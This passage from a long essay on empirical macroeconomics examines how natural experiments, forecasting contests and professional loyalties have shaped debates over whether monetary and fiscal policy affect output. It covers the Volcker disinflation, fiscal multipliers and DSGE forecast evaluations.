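Y(t+h) = a(h) + b(h)S(t) + past values of S and Y + error,

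where Y is unemployment, for example, and S is 1 in the month of a tightening, −1 in the month of the loosening and 0 otherwise. Estimating the equation separately for each horizon *h* shows how the effect, b(h), develops over time.

A tightening raised unemployment by 1.6 points after 27 months and lowered output by 4.4 percent after nine quarters, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Inflation began to fall only after about a year and ended about 1.5 points lower. When the Romers dropped any one shock, the estimated effect on output in the first two years barely changed, so no single episode, including Volcker's, produced it. But the results don't rule out that oil contributed to several episodes at once.

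The Romers tentatively identified another shock in July 2022 and expected large effects on output and inflation in 2023 and 2024. Inflation fell faster than their estimates implied, but unemployment rose only from 3.5 percent to 4.1 percent over the next 27 months, and output grew by nearly 3 percent in both years. If the tightening reduced output by 4.4 percent, the economy would have grown by nearly 5 percent a year without it. Recovering supply chains and high immigration may have raised growth, but probably not by that much. The average effect in the Romers' sample therefore seems to have been a poor guide to this episode.

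The estimated size of the effect also depends heavily on method. In 2004 the Romers proposed another way to find random policy changes, by removing from each interest-rate change the part that the Federal Reserve's own forecasts could explain. Olivier Coibion pointed out that this gave peak effects about six times as large as those from a standard vector autoregression. Part of the gap is because interest rates also rise more in the Romers' estimates. Nakamura and Steinsson corrected for this by dividing the total loss of industrial production over three years by the total rise in the real interest rate. Their six estimates, from two sets of shocks and three methods of tracing the effects, ranged from 0.7 to 3.5.

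### The Volcker disinflation

Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. The table gives the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans, and the real rate, which is the funds rate minus inflation over the previous twelve months. All figures are percentages.

| | Federal funds rate | Inflation | Real rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | 11 | 12 | −1 | 6.0 |
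| April 1980 | 18 | 15 | 3 | 6.9 |
| July 1980 | 9 | 13 | −4 | 7.8 |
| July 1981 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 7.2 |
| December 1982 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 10.8 |

The Federal Reserve tightened until early 1980, eased sharply when the economy shrank, and then tightened again. Output fell, recovered and fell again, largely in step with policy. This timing makes the episode persuasive, but it fits poorly with Friedman's view that monetary policy works with long and variable lags.

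Each school could still find support for its views in the episode. Keynesians had correctly predicted that tight money would raise unemployment, which would in turn lower inflation, but many had expected a much larger loss of output. In 1978 Arthur Okun collected estimates that lowering inflation by one percentage point would reduce output by between 6 and 18 percent of a year's total. Later estimates for the Volcker years are mostly between 2 and 3 percent. Monetarists attributed both the recession and the disinflation to slower money growth, even though they disliked how the Federal Reserve controlled money.

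The new classical economists had suggested that disinflation need not cause a deep recession. Sargent argued in the early 1980s that four European hyperinflations had ended quickly, with little loss of output, once governments made a believable change in policy. After the deepest American recession since the 1930s, supporters of this view could say that the public had not believed Volcker, because he had reversed course in 1980 and federal deficits were growing. In Lucas's theory, tighter money that people don't expect causes a recession. This defense is plausible, but nobody had measured Volcker's credibility beforehand or agreed how much he needed to avoid a deep recession.

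Real-business-cycle theorists could point to other causes. Oil shocks hit in September 1979 and February 1981, and the government restricted credit between March and July 1980. Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn argued in 2012 that Reagan's tax cuts may have deepened the second recession because they were phased in, which gave people a reason to wait for lower tax rates before working and investing more. New Keynesians could explain the episode most easily, since slow-moving wages and prices imply that disinflation lowers output even when people understand the policy.

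Paul Romer calls the episode a "clean test" of the claim that monetary policy does not matter. He argues that the Federal Reserve held its rate about 5 percentage points above inflation, except during the first recession, and that this reduced output. In his view, anyone who denies this effect has to assume an imaginary shock that raised real rates at just the right time.

In *Paul Romer, Macroeconomics, and Trouble*, the economist Arnold Kling admits that Volcker's disinflation is the hardest evidence for doubters like him to explain, but he thinks much of the rise in the real rate came from falling inflation. The table supports him if one compares August 1979 with December 1982. The funds rate was 2 points lower at the end, so all of the rise in the real rate came from lower inflation. But by July 1981, when the second recession began, the real rate had risen by 9 points, and 8 of those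 came from the higher funds rate.

Kling also says that nobody can prove that changes in the money supply were independent of the economy. He suggests that bond investors may deserve the credit for the disinflation, and notes that long-term interest rates rose. The yield on ten-year government bonds went from about 9 percent in August 1979 to over 15 percent two years later. But long-term yields also rise when investors expect the central bank to keep short-term rates high, so the increase doesn't favor Kling's explanation over Romer's.

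Kling is right that the episode falls short of proof, and "clean" is too strong a word for it, because the period included two oil shocks, credit controls and a large tax cut. But the credit controls can't explain the second recession, and oil was still expensive when output recovered in late 1980. Monetary policy can account for every turn in the economy during the episode, while a nonmonetary explanation requires a different cause for each.

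### Exchange rates after Bretton Woods

Under the Bretton Woods system, governments held the exchange rates between their currencies nearly fixed. The system collapsed in early 1973, and Mussa published a comparison of the periods before and after in 1986. He studied real exchange rates, which measure the price of foreign goods relative to domestic goods in the same currency:

change in real exchange rate = change in price of foreign currency + foreign inflation − domestic inflation.

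If the German mark gains 4 percent against the dollar in a month when prices rise by 0.5 percent in both countries, German goods become 4 percent more expensive relative to American goods. Nakamura and Steinsson calculate that the standard deviation of monthly changes in this relative price, the real exchange rate, was more than four times as high in the two years after the switch from fixed to floating rates in February 1973 as in the two years before. If monetary policy had no real effects, the switch would not have changed how much the real exchange rate moved.

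The timing makes this stronger evidence than most. Bretton Woods collapsed because the United States had allowed more inflation than Germany and Japan for years, and that slow buildup would not make exchange rates more volatile within a single month. The oil embargo came eight months later. In 1988 Alan Stockman offered an explanation that did not require sticky prices. A government with a fixed exchange rate may restrict trade or capital flows when its reserves run low, and such restrictions can steady the real exchange rate. Even in his account, the choice of exchange-rate system has real effects, even if they come through trade policy.

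Oleg Itskhoki and Dmitry Mukhin accepted Mussa's finding but not the usual conclusion that prices must be sticky. In "Mussa Puzzle Redux," they showed that inflation, consumption, output and net exports did not become correspondingly more volatile after 1973. Standard sticky-price models predict that output and consumption should have, because people change what they buy when German goods suddenly become much cheaper or more expensive. Together with Mussa's finding, this counts against both flexible-price models and standard New Keynesian ones.

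Their own explanation relies on a small group of financial firms that bear most of the risk of holding foreign currency. When the exchange rate is fixed, these firms face little risk and readily take the other side of a large currency trade, so the trade hardly moves the rate. When the rate floats, they want to be paid for the extra risk, and the same trade moves the rate a lot. This can happen even if every shop changes its prices daily. Mussa's evidence therefore remains strong against complete monetary neutrality, but it does not show that nominal rigidity is the reason neutrality fails.

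### The 2009 stimulus

Christina Romer also helped make the best-known forecast in the dispute over fiscal policy. In January 2009 she and Jared Bernstein, both advisers to President-elect Barack Obama, projected the effects of a stimulus plan worth about $775 billion. They expected unemployment to peak just below 8 percent with the plan and at about 9 percent without it, then fall to 7.0 percent with the plan and 8.8 percent without it by the end of 2010. Congress passed a similar plan in February, but unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 and averaged 9.5 percent in the last quarter of 2010.

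Opponents pointed out that unemployment was higher with the stimulus than the government had predicted without it. Supporters answered that the recession had been worse than anyone knew. The projection required two numbers, the unemployment rate without the stimulus and the stimulus's effect on that rate, but economists could observe only their sum.

| Interpretation of late 2010 | Unemployment without stimulus | Effect of stimulus | Unemployment with stimulus |
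|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 projection | 8.8 | −1.8 | 7.0 |
| It worked, but the recession was worse | 11.3 | −1.8 | 9.5 |
| It did nothing | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| It did harm | 8.8 | +0.7 | 9.5 |

The last interpretation is the weakest, because unemployment passed 8 percent in February 2009, before the government could have spent much of the money. The first official estimate, published later in January, showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 percent at the end of 2008, but statisticians later revised this to more than 8 percent. Romer and Bernstein had noted that some private forecasters expected unemployment to reach 11 percent without a plan. So the baseline forecast was clearly too low, but that doesn't show that the stimulus lowered unemployment by 1.8 points.

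The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law had lowered unemployment by between 0.7 and 1.8 points in the second quarter of 2010. It mostly applied multipliers from earlier research to the money spent, so the estimate could not test them. Economists had disagreed about these multipliers from the start. John Cogan, Tobias Cwik, John Taylor and Volker Wieland used the Smets-Wouters model in 2009 and found that extra government spending would raise output at the end of 2010 by only about a sixth as much as Romer and Bernstein expected. Much of the difference came from assumptions about how long the Federal Reserve would keep interest rates low and how long the extra spending would last.

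### Why regional multipliers are not national ones

One way economists can estimate a national multiplier, the rise in total output for each extra dollar of government spending, is to study wars, because governments don't usually start wars to end recessions. Robert Barro and Charles Redlick used American defense spending and found a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.7. But patriotism may lead people to work harder in wartime, which would inflate the estimate, while rationing reduces it. Almost all the information comes from the two world wars and, to a lesser extent, the Korean War. Using only later data, Barro and Redlick could not rule out any remotely plausible value.

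Comparing regions gives economists many more observations. In *Assessing the Effects of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2015) describe their work on American military buildups. California makes many weapons and Illinois makes few, so a national buildup raises spending much more in California. The method assumes only that the United States doesn't start military buildups because California is doing badly compared with Illinois. They found that an extra dollar of military spending in California relative to Illinois raised California's output by about $1.50 relative to Illinois, a multiplier of about 1.5. Other regional studies, which used federal aid formulas, pension-fund windfalls and crackdowns on the Mafia in Italian towns, mostly found multipliers between 1.5 and 2.

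These results don't contradict the lower national estimates. When national spending rises, the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates and Congress may raise taxes. Both changes affect all the states, so comparing one state with another leaves out their effects.

| | Change in California's output | Change in Illinois's output | Regional multiplier | National multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank raises interest rates | +$12 billion | −$3 billion | 1.5 | 0.9 |
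| Central bank holds rates at zero | +$18 billion | +$3 billion | 1.5 | 2.1 |

If interest rates rise during a boom in California, they reduce spending both there and in Illinois. If nothing offsets the boom, Californians spend some of their new income on goods from Illinois. The regional multiplier is the same in both cases, so a government can't use it to determine whether the national multiplier is 0.9 or 2.1.

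### How an estimate can rule out a model

Regional multipliers still help economists judge which models are right. Nakamura and Steinsson simulated a military buildup in several models with more than one region. The textbook real-business-cycle and New Keynesian models both gave regional multipliers well below the estimate of 1.5, because people in these models work less in other jobs when the government demands more weapons. A model in which output responds more strongly to demand could match the estimate. The national multiplier in that model is large when interest rates are stuck at zero, but it can be small when the central bank responds. The estimate is therefore evidence for models of this kind, and economists need one of them to calculate the effect of a particular policy.

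National multipliers are less useful for this purpose because most credible American estimates lie between 0.5 and 1, and both schools' models can produce a number in that range.

Tax rebates provide an even cleaner example, because the American government mailed the 2001 and 2008 checks in an effectively random order. Households spent about 25 percent of the money on food and other nondurable goods within three months. In the simplest models, people who can borrow freely and insure against bad luck spread a rebate over the rest of their lives. Over 30 years, that is about $8 of a $1,000 rebate each quarter, instead of $250. The finding contradicts these models whether or not prices are sticky and whatever causes recessions. It does not establish how much a rebate raises national output, which also depends on how firms, workers and the central bank respond.

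The same reasoning applies to monetary policy. In a standard real-business-cycle model, a random change in monetary policy affects inflation but not output. If output responds, the model is wrong, regardless of how it treats investment or taxes. This is a better test than comparing overall variances, which depend on every part of a model. Its strength still depends on the evidence that the policy change was random.

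Economists can get much closer to a randomized experiment by looking at interest rates in the half hour around a Federal Reserve announcement. Investors have already taken public news into account by then, so a sudden movement mostly reflects the announcement. Nakamura and Steinsson found that real interest rates up to several years ahead moved almost one for one with nominal rates, while expected inflation hardly changed. This supports models in which prices adjust slowly. However, a typical surprise is only about 0.05 percentage points, too small for economists to separate its effect on output from everything else that happens over the next year. Forecasters also tend to raise their growth forecasts after a surprise tightening, perhaps because they infer that the Federal Reserve has seen good news. A fully expected tightening would not have this effect.

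### What the studies changed

These studies changed what a model has to explain. Kydland and Prescott had judged their model by whether it matched variances and correlations. By the late 1990s, New Keynesians were choosing models partly by whether output and inflation responded to a monetary shock as they seemed to in the data. Economists now also expect many models of household spending to match the response to tax rebates. Because several groups can test different models against the same estimate, no school can set its own standard as easily as before. But a model can still match the estimates for the wrong reason, as the New Keynesian models with indexation did.

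Volcker's disinflation, the Romers' dates and Mussa's exchange rates made the claim that monetary policy has no real effects much harder to defend, because they all count against it and have different weaknesses. But Nakamura and Steinsson report that a significant fraction of the macroeconomists they asked said something like "I know it in my bones" that monetary policy does not affect output. Economists who accept that it does now disagree mostly about the size of the effect and which friction causes it. The national fiscal multiplier is less settled, because it depends on what the central bank does and economists have few large, unplanned changes in spending to study.

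## Why forecasting records did not pick a winner

Natural experiments are rare, but governments, central banks and private firms have published forecasts of output and inflation every few months for decades, and anyone can compare them with what happened. A school that understood the economy better than its rivals should have produced better forecasts. But simple statistical rules that belonged to no school often forecast best, and the differences in accuracy among serious forecasters were usually too small to show which school was right.

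### Simple rules against large models

Economists at the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania built the FRB-MIT-PENN model, one of the big Keynesian models of the 1960s. In *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, Nelson (1972) compared its forecasts one quarter ahead with those of equations that used only a variable's own past. Such an equation might predict that output will grow next quarter by 0.5 percent plus 0.3 times this quarter's growth. It does not model households, firms or government. In the few years after the period used to fit the equations, they had a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome) than the FRB-MIT-PENN model for most variables.

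This embarrassed the Keynesians but did not help the monetarists. In 1975 Nelson and J. Phillip Cooper added the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's small monetarist model to the comparison. They found that combining forecasts could improve on a single forecast, which could not happen if one forecast already contained all the useful information in the others.

The Phillips curve did no better in a later test. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) evaluated forecasts of inflation over the coming year, using about 15 years of data starting in 1984. The forecasts came from a textbook Phillips curve, two more elaborate statistical versions and the Federal Reserve's staff. They compared these with a naive rule that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last year. None of the forecasts had a lower root mean squared error, a measure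 of the typical size of forecast errors, than the naive rule, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip.

The ranking of forecasts depends on the years chosen. Phillips-curve forecasts lost to simple rules in the mid-1990s but beat them in the late 1990s. The naive rule also seems to have broken down in the 2000s, according to Stock and Watson (2010).

Monetarists could not gain from the Phillips curve's poor forecasts because their own warnings of rising inflation had failed in the 1980s. Nobody could adopt the naive rule as a theory, because it predicts 3 percent inflation after a year of 3 percent inflation whether the central bank plans to double interest rates or cut them to zero.

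### A DSGE model against the Federal Reserve

Smets and Wouters persuaded many central banks to take DSGE models seriously, partly by showing that their model forecast well compared with vector autoregressions. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, checked this under stricter conditions. For each Federal Reserve policy meeting from 1992 to 2004, they re-estimated the model using only the figures available at the time. They compared its forecasts with those of a Bayesian vector autoregression and with the Greenbook, the staff forecast for the meeting. This gave 104 forecasts, two in each quarter.

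By root mean squared error, the DSGE model matched or beat both rivals at almost every horizon. The exception was inflation in the very near future, where the Greenbook was better. Edge and Gürkaynak then asked how good the best forecast was. They estimated

actual value = *a* + *b* × forecast + error.

A good forecast would give an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 1 and explain much of the variation in the actual values. The table shows the percentage each method explained.

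| | DSGE model | Vector autoregression | Greenbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 13 | 17 | 48 |
| Inflation, three quarters later | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Output growth, current quarter | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Output growth, three quarters later | 8 | 1 | 0 |

None of the three methods was very useful for forecasting three quarters ahead. The DSGE model's typical error for inflation a little over a year ahead was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. A forecast of 2 percent therefore had a 95 percent range of about 0.2 to 3.8 percent, which Edge and Gürkaynak considered too wide to be much use for policy.

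Christopher Sims, in a comment published with the paper, rejected the word "poor" because he thought a forecast is poor only if some other feasible method would have done better. Edge and Gürkaynak had found that a constant forecast did about as well as the three methods and often better, but their constant was the average over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 1992. Among the methods a forecaster could have used, the DSGE model beat the vector autoregression by a statistically significant margin, though not the Greenbook. Sims also thought the wide range was simply honest. The Swedish central bank's published 90 percent range for inflation at a similar horizon was even wider, at about 4.8 points.

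Sims was right about the constant, but one of the model's wins, which seems to reverse Atkeson and Ohanian's result, may come partly from an easier benchmark. Edge and Gürkaynak reported that the model beat a random walk that projected the latest quarter's inflation forward. Atkeson and Ohanian's random walk used the average of the past four quarters. Suppose inflation in each quarter is a constant plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasting a later quarter from the latest one gives a typical error of √2, or 1.41, while using the average of the last four reduces it to √1.25, or 1.12.

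### The 2008 crisis

The years in that comparison fall within the Great Moderation, the period of unusually steady growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. Leading economists took some credit for it. In 2003 Robert Lucas told the American Economic Association that macroeconomics had solved the central problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes," and argued that further stabilization would bring only small gains. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, suggested that much of the calm was due to better monetary policy. In the summer of 2008 Olivier Blanchard judged that the state of macroeconomics was good. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, and the American recession worsened into the deepest since the 1930s.

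Blanchard (2025), in *Convergence?*, concedes that the profession "had missed the complexity and importance of the financial system." He still defends his earlier verdict, saying he meant that economists were building a structure they could agree on. That fairly describes how research was going, but the agreement is not very reassuring because the structure left out banks.

Almost nobody forecast well. Edge and Gürkaynak extended their comparison to 2010 using Blue Chip forecasts, which average the predictions of about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms. The DSGE model, the vector autoregression and the private forecasters all failed to predict the recession and then its severity. The private forecasts improved as each quarter approached because forecasters could use monthly figures and the news. The two models used only data from earlier quarters, and during the crisis they forecast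 deeply negative interest rates.

Forecasters usually miss recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied private forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted 153 years in which a country's output fell. In April of the preceding year, the average forecast had predicted a fall in only five of them. Forecasts from official institutions were almost identical, so both groups missed the same recessions. Forecasters who all expect growth make similar errors when output falls, and those errors are little help in judging which of them has the better theory.

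A few economists did warn of trouble. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that new financial products were encouraging hidden risks. But his argument was about the incentives of bankers and fund managers, and a supporter of any of the four schools could have accepted it.

The schools explained the crash differently after it happened. New Keynesians blamed a collapse in demand while interest rates could not fall below zero. Scott Sumner blamed the Federal Reserve for letting total spending fall in 2008. Casey Mulligan, who used a neoclassical model, attributed much of the drop in hours worked to more generous benefits, which reduced the reward for working. None of them had published a forecast of the crash based on these explanations, so the forecasting record could not show which explanation was right.

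Model builders mostly responded by adding financial frictions, which are obstacles to lending such as a lender's fear that a borrower will default. Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist had published the best-known version in 1999. A firm with $100 of assets and $80 of debt has a net worth of $20, so its assets are five times its net worth. If the assets lose 10 percent of their value, its net worth halves to $10 and the ratio rises to nine. Lenders see more risk and charge more for credit. The firm then invests less, which lowers asset prices and reduces other firms' net worth, so a modest loss can grow into a deep recession.

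The idea of financial frictions was available before 2008, but the standard Smets-Wouters model left it out. Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide later compared forecasts from versions of the model with and without these frictions. The version with frictions did better in periods of financial distress, and the one without them did better in calm periods. An economist who judged the two on the years from 1992 to 2006 could reasonably have kept the version without frictions, which was the worse choice for 2008.

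Edge and Gürkaynak wrote that the real test of the new models would be the first business cycle after economists built them. A pandemic caused the next American recession, which began in February 2020. No school claimed to forecast pandemics, so that recession was a poor test of the new models.

### How many forecasts it takes

Even without crises, it takes a long time to show that one forecaster is better than another. Suppose two forecasters make normally distributed errors that average zero and are independent from one quarter to the next. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point for the better forecaster and 1.2 for the worse one, with a correlation of 0.8 between them because the same surprises affect both. The mean squared errors are then 1.00 and 1.44, a difference large enough to matter to a central bank.

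Now take the worse forecaster's squared error minus the better one's in each quarter. The average difference is 0.44. Its variance is

2(1.0)⁴ + 2(1.2)⁴ − 4(0.8 × 1.0 × 1.2)² = 2.46,

so its standard deviation is 1.57, more than three times the average. An economist who tests at the 5 percent level and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the lead needs the true average to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero. The required number of forecasts is

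*n* = (2.8 × 1.57 / 0.44)² ≈ 100,

or 25 years of quarterly data. After ten years, the chance of detecting the lead is only about 43 percent. If the worse forecaster's standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the test needs about 330 forecasts, which would take more than 80 years.

Most of the interesting forecasts look a year ahead, and these overlap. A forecast made in January for the coming year shares nine months with one made in April, so a surprise in the summer spoils both. If each year's error is the sum of four equally large quarterly surprises, the squared-error differences have correlations of 9/16, 1/4 and 1/16 with those one, two and three quarters earlier. The required sample grows by a factor of

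1 + 2(9/16 + 1/4 + 1/16) = 2.75,

to about 275 quarters, or almost 69 years.

Larger gaps in accuracy show up sooner, which is why Edge and Gürkaynak could distinguish the DSGE model from the vector autoregression. But their 104 forecasts cover only 13 years and come in pairs made weeks apart, so they contain much less information than 104 independent forecasts would. The economy also changes while the evidence accumulates. Romer and Romer found in 2000 that the Greenbook forecast inflation very well up to two years ahead. Their data included the large swings of the 1970s and early 1980s, whereas from 1992 there was little movement to forecast.

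Models also change before they build up a long forecasting record. The American version of the Smets-Wouters model appeared in 2007, so it will not have a 25-year record of genuine forecasts until 2032. By then its supporters will have replaced it several times, and they can say that the record belongs to an older version.

### What a score measures

Published forecasts rarely come from a model alone, because forecasters correct the equations by hand with add-factors. *Forecasts with Quarterly Macroeconometric Models*, a study of two large American models from the era of Nelson's test, therefore reports separate errors for different ways of adjusting the equations' constants. In 1972, Michael Evans, Yoel Haitovsky and George Treyz found that forecasters' published predictions were often more accurate than the same models' predictions, even when the models were given the correct figures for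 government spending and other outside variables. The forecasters' judgment had been making up for faults in the models.

One way to test a model apart from its forecaster is to remove the forecaster's judgmental adjustments. Ronald Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, compared the available models mechanically and found that they were not generally better than simple rules. Lawrence Klein and two colleagues objected that nobody used the models this way. A bad score without the adjustments therefore applies to a procedure that Keynesian forecasters never recommended, but if the adjustments are kept, a good score may be due to the forecaster's experience instead of Keynesian theory.

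DSGE forecasts also have this problem, even though a computer produces them. Ricardo Reis, the other discussant of Edge and Gürkaynak's paper, noted that economists had chosen the model's habits, adjustment costs and pricing rules after looking at data into the 2000s. A "forecast" for 1992 used only the figures available in 1992, but the model behind it was designed partly in light of later events. The Fed staff who wrote the Greenbook forecasts did not have this hindsight.

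Successful policy can also make a good model look useless. Suppose inflation next year will be

2 + predictable pressure − effect of tighter policy + surprise.

When the central bank sees inflation heading for 3 percent instead of 2, it tightens enough to take 1 point off. Inflation is then always 2 percent plus a surprise. An economist who knows the equation for inflation exactly will forecast 2 percent every year and explain none of the variation. Someone who thinks inflation just moves randomly around 2 percent will have the same record. Only the economist knows that inflation would have been 3 percent if the bank had done nothing.

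Edge and Gürkaynak used this argument to conclude that forecasting in the Great Moderation was a poor test of a model, and even that poor forecasts could count in its favor. The second claim is too strong. The Smets-Wouters model doesn't imply that inflation is completely unpredictable, and Edge and Gürkaynak did not calculate how much predictability it does imply. David Romer noted in the discussion that baseline New Keynesian models make inflation partly predictable whenever slack in the economy is. Reis added that if policy had been keeping errors small, the large and persistent errors of 2008–10 should have been very unlikely, unless policy had suddenly stopped working. Short-term interest rates fell almost to zero in December 2008, which weakened policy, but by then the recession was a year old.

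Sims made a better argument for the model. Interest rates moved a lot in those years, partly in predictable ways, and the model implies that they have strong effects on output and inflation. If the model had been badly wrong about these effects, it should have forecast swings in output and inflation that never came. Its forecasts of steady growth and inflation were therefore weak evidence that it had the effects of policy about right.

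### Knowing causes without knowing the future

To forecast inflation, an economist has to know how the economy responds to oil prices, taxes and interest rates, and also how each of them is about to change. A model can be right about the responses and still forecast badly because no one knows the changes in advance. Reis compared macroeconomists with researchers who had estimated how an American education law, No Child Left Behind, affected test scores. Nobody expected those researchers to forecast the scores for 2012, or thought less of their estimate because they couldn't.

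Reis gave an example of what a DSGE model can do instead. The model could not forecast the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it could estimate the effect of the Federal Reserve's response. Reis compared the interest rates that the model had forecast before the attacks with the much lower rates that the Federal Reserve chose, and used the model to estimate the effect of the difference. It estimated that the cuts raised inflation in the second quarter of 2003 by almost 0.3 percentage points. Actual inflation that quarter was 0.3 percent, so without the cuts it would have been close to zero.

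A central bank would find this estimate more useful than a slightly better forecast, but it is much harder to check because no one observed the economy without the cuts. Reis suggested comparing such estimates with natural experiments, and he admitted that the model's poor forecasts were a reason to trust its estimates less.

McDonald and Shalizi put the objection more strongly, arguing that a model with the right causal structure should be able to forecast, even though a model can forecast well without representing causes. The argument is sound if it means that the true model, with the right parameters, will forecast as well as any method can from the same information. But economists have to estimate the parameters, and a simple false rule can forecast better than a complicated true model whose parameters are badly estimated.

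In their simulation, the Smets-Wouters model's forecasts of artificial data it had generated improved until it had about 100 years of data to learn from. After that, its errors stayed slightly above those of a forecaster who knew the true parameters. Yet its estimate of a parameter that governs how labor supply responds to wages was about 93 percent too low. Two economists could therefore have similar forecasting records while one was badly wrong about how people would respond to a tax on wages.

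### When failure should count

Supporters can take these excuses too far. If forecasts never count, a school loses its only regularly scheduled test and must base its claim to know the effects of policy on other evidence.

McDonald and Shalizi's relabeling test suggests how weak forecast accuracy can be as evidence for a model. They fitted the Smets-Wouters model to 200 quarters of American data and forecast the next 51, from 2006 to 2018. They repeated this for each of the 5,039 wrong ways of assigning the seven data series to the model's variables. About 38 percent of the wrong assignments had smaller forecast errors on average than the right one. The mean squared error for output growth was 2.32 with the correct labels and 0.39 with one set of wrong labels.

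The result is less damaging on other measures. Only 8 percent of the wrong assignments gave a higher probability than the correct one to what happened in those 51 quarters, and none fitted the earlier data better once the priors were included. The test period is also short and contains the financial crisis, so some of the wrong assignments may have done better by chance. Still, giving the model the wrong data series for hours worked should make its forecasts much worse.

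Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence against a model than a single large miss. A surprise can excuse one bad forecast, but a correct model should be too optimistic about as often as it is too pessimistic. Bias also takes less time to detect. If a forecaster's average error is half the standard deviation of the errors, about 31 independent forecasts give an 80 percent chance of finding the bias, compared with 100 in the contest above. In McDonald and Shalizi's test, the Smets-Wouters model was late to register the 2009 recession, underestimated it, and then kept predicting a much stronger recovery than the one that came, even ten years later. A sudden shock cannot explain a decade of overly optimistic forecasts, so something in the model was wrong, though the fault may have been in the assumed trend in productivity rather than the account of sticky prices.

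Missed recessions should also lower confidence in anyone who claims to predict them. Suppose a forecaster says she can predict half of all recessions a year ahead, while a skeptic thinks she would catch one in twenty. If she misses five in a row, the odds that the skeptic is right rise by a factor of (0.95/0.5)⁵, or about 25. But most DSGE models, whether real-business-cycle or New Keynesian, attribute recessions largely to shocks that nobody can foresee. Their supporters never claimed to predict recessions, so a missed one does little to lower confidence in the models.

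An economist can also lose confidence in one model without learning which one to use instead. When every school has missed the same recession, the miss doesn't change how they rank against each other. A government considering a tax cut still needs an estimate of its effects, and the simple rules that won many forecasting contests can't provide one.

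## How training, loyalty, politics and employers sustain doctrines

When economists can't tell from the data or forecasting records which of two models is better, they still have to choose which one to teach, extend and use. Their teachers, friends, political views and employers can influence that choice. The evidence for this influence ranges from a randomized experiment to gossip.

### Romer's account of deference

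Romer criticized how macroeconomists estimate their models and offered what he called "my conjecture" about why they put up with the results. In his account, a few talented researchers earn respect through advances in mathematical modeling. Respect turns into deference, and others begin to work on whatever these leaders recommend. In a healthy science, people who have never met can coordinate their work because they are all trying to explain the same facts. Researchers who take direction from leaders no longer need facts to coordinate, and they give the leaders' theory priority over facts that contradict it. Eventually the leaders judge progress by the purity of the mathematics.

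Romer took the pattern from Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* (2007). Smolin criticized string theorists, who describe particles as vibrations of tiny strings and have struggled to test the idea. He thought they were extremely self-confident, unusually uniform in their views, and attached to their group much as people are to a religion or a political party. They drew a sharp line between themselves and other experts and took no interest in those experts' work. He also thought they read the evidence optimistically and did not appreciate how much risk research ought to involve. Romer saw striking parallels in macroeconomics. The string theorists' excuse was that nobody can collect data at the energies their theory describes, but Smolin replied that physics had plenty of other unexplained facts to work on. Romer concluded that researchers in both fields had chosen to neglect facts.

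Romer also had to explain why so few economists said such things in public. He argued that a professor who attacks a revered leader may lose publications and honors. Romer had left academia and cared little about either, so he had less to lose by speaking. Other economists had told him that young researchers were in a weaker position than before, because the number of new PhDs had grown relative to the number of tenure-track jobs.

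Silence gives this argument only limited support, because an economist may stay quiet out of fear of retaliation, disagreement with Romer or lack of interest, and an observer cannot tell which. Open dissent did not always ruin a career. Lawrence Summers was about 31 when he attacked Prescott in print, and he later became president of Harvard. But he was already at Harvard, where Prescott had few followers, so his success is weak evidence of how the same article would have affected the career of a young economist at Minnesota.

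### Lucas, Prescott and Sargent

Romer thought loyalty made the problem worse. Lucas, Prescott and Sargent had faced sarcastic and sometimes mistaken criticism together in the 1970s, and he believed this created a bond that later distorted their scientific judgment.

Romer argued that Lucas played down the effects of money in 2003 to support his friend Prescott, which was the "only possible explanation" he could see. In his address to the American Economic Association that year, Lucas concluded that more predictable monetary policy would be worth only hundredths of a percent of consumption. He also endorsed Prescott's calculation attributing 84 percent of the variability of output to technology shocks. Romer pointed out that, according to Cochrane, this estimate had a t-statistic of about 1.2. That implies a standard error of about 70 percentage points, so the usual margin of two standard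 errors covered everything from 0 to 100 percent. Lucas had taken the effects of money more seriously in his 1995 Nobel lecture. He did so again in 2013, when he wrote that he saw the recession after Lehman Brothers failed much as Friedman and Schwartz had seen the Great Depression.

There is at least one other. Lucas had published a similar calculation in 1987. For a household with logarithmic utility, a common assumption, the removal of all fluctuations in consumption is worth a share of consumption equal to about

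σ²/2,

where σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. In the postwar United States σ was about 3.2 percent, so the gain is 0.032²/2, or about 0.05 percent. The formula doesn't depend on what causes recessions. Lucas would have arrived at a tiny number even if he had blamed every one of them on the Federal Reserve. Critics object that the calculation spreads the losses evenly over everyone, when the unemployed bear most of them, but a weak assumption is no sign of loyalty to Prescott. His endorsement of the 84 percent figure is harder to defend.

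Romer's second example is about Sargent. In 1980 Lucas filtered American data from 1953 to 1977 to leave only slow movements, and found that money and prices moved in proportion, as the quantity theory of money predicts. In 2011 Sargent and Paolo Surico applied Lucas's method to data from after the Volcker disinflation and got a very different result. According to Romer, they avoided saying plainly that Lucas's method had depended on a doubtful assumption about how the central bank supplied money. They wrote instead that Lucas had meant to show how fragile his result was. Romer thought Sargent would have been much blunter if a Keynesian had written the 1980 article.

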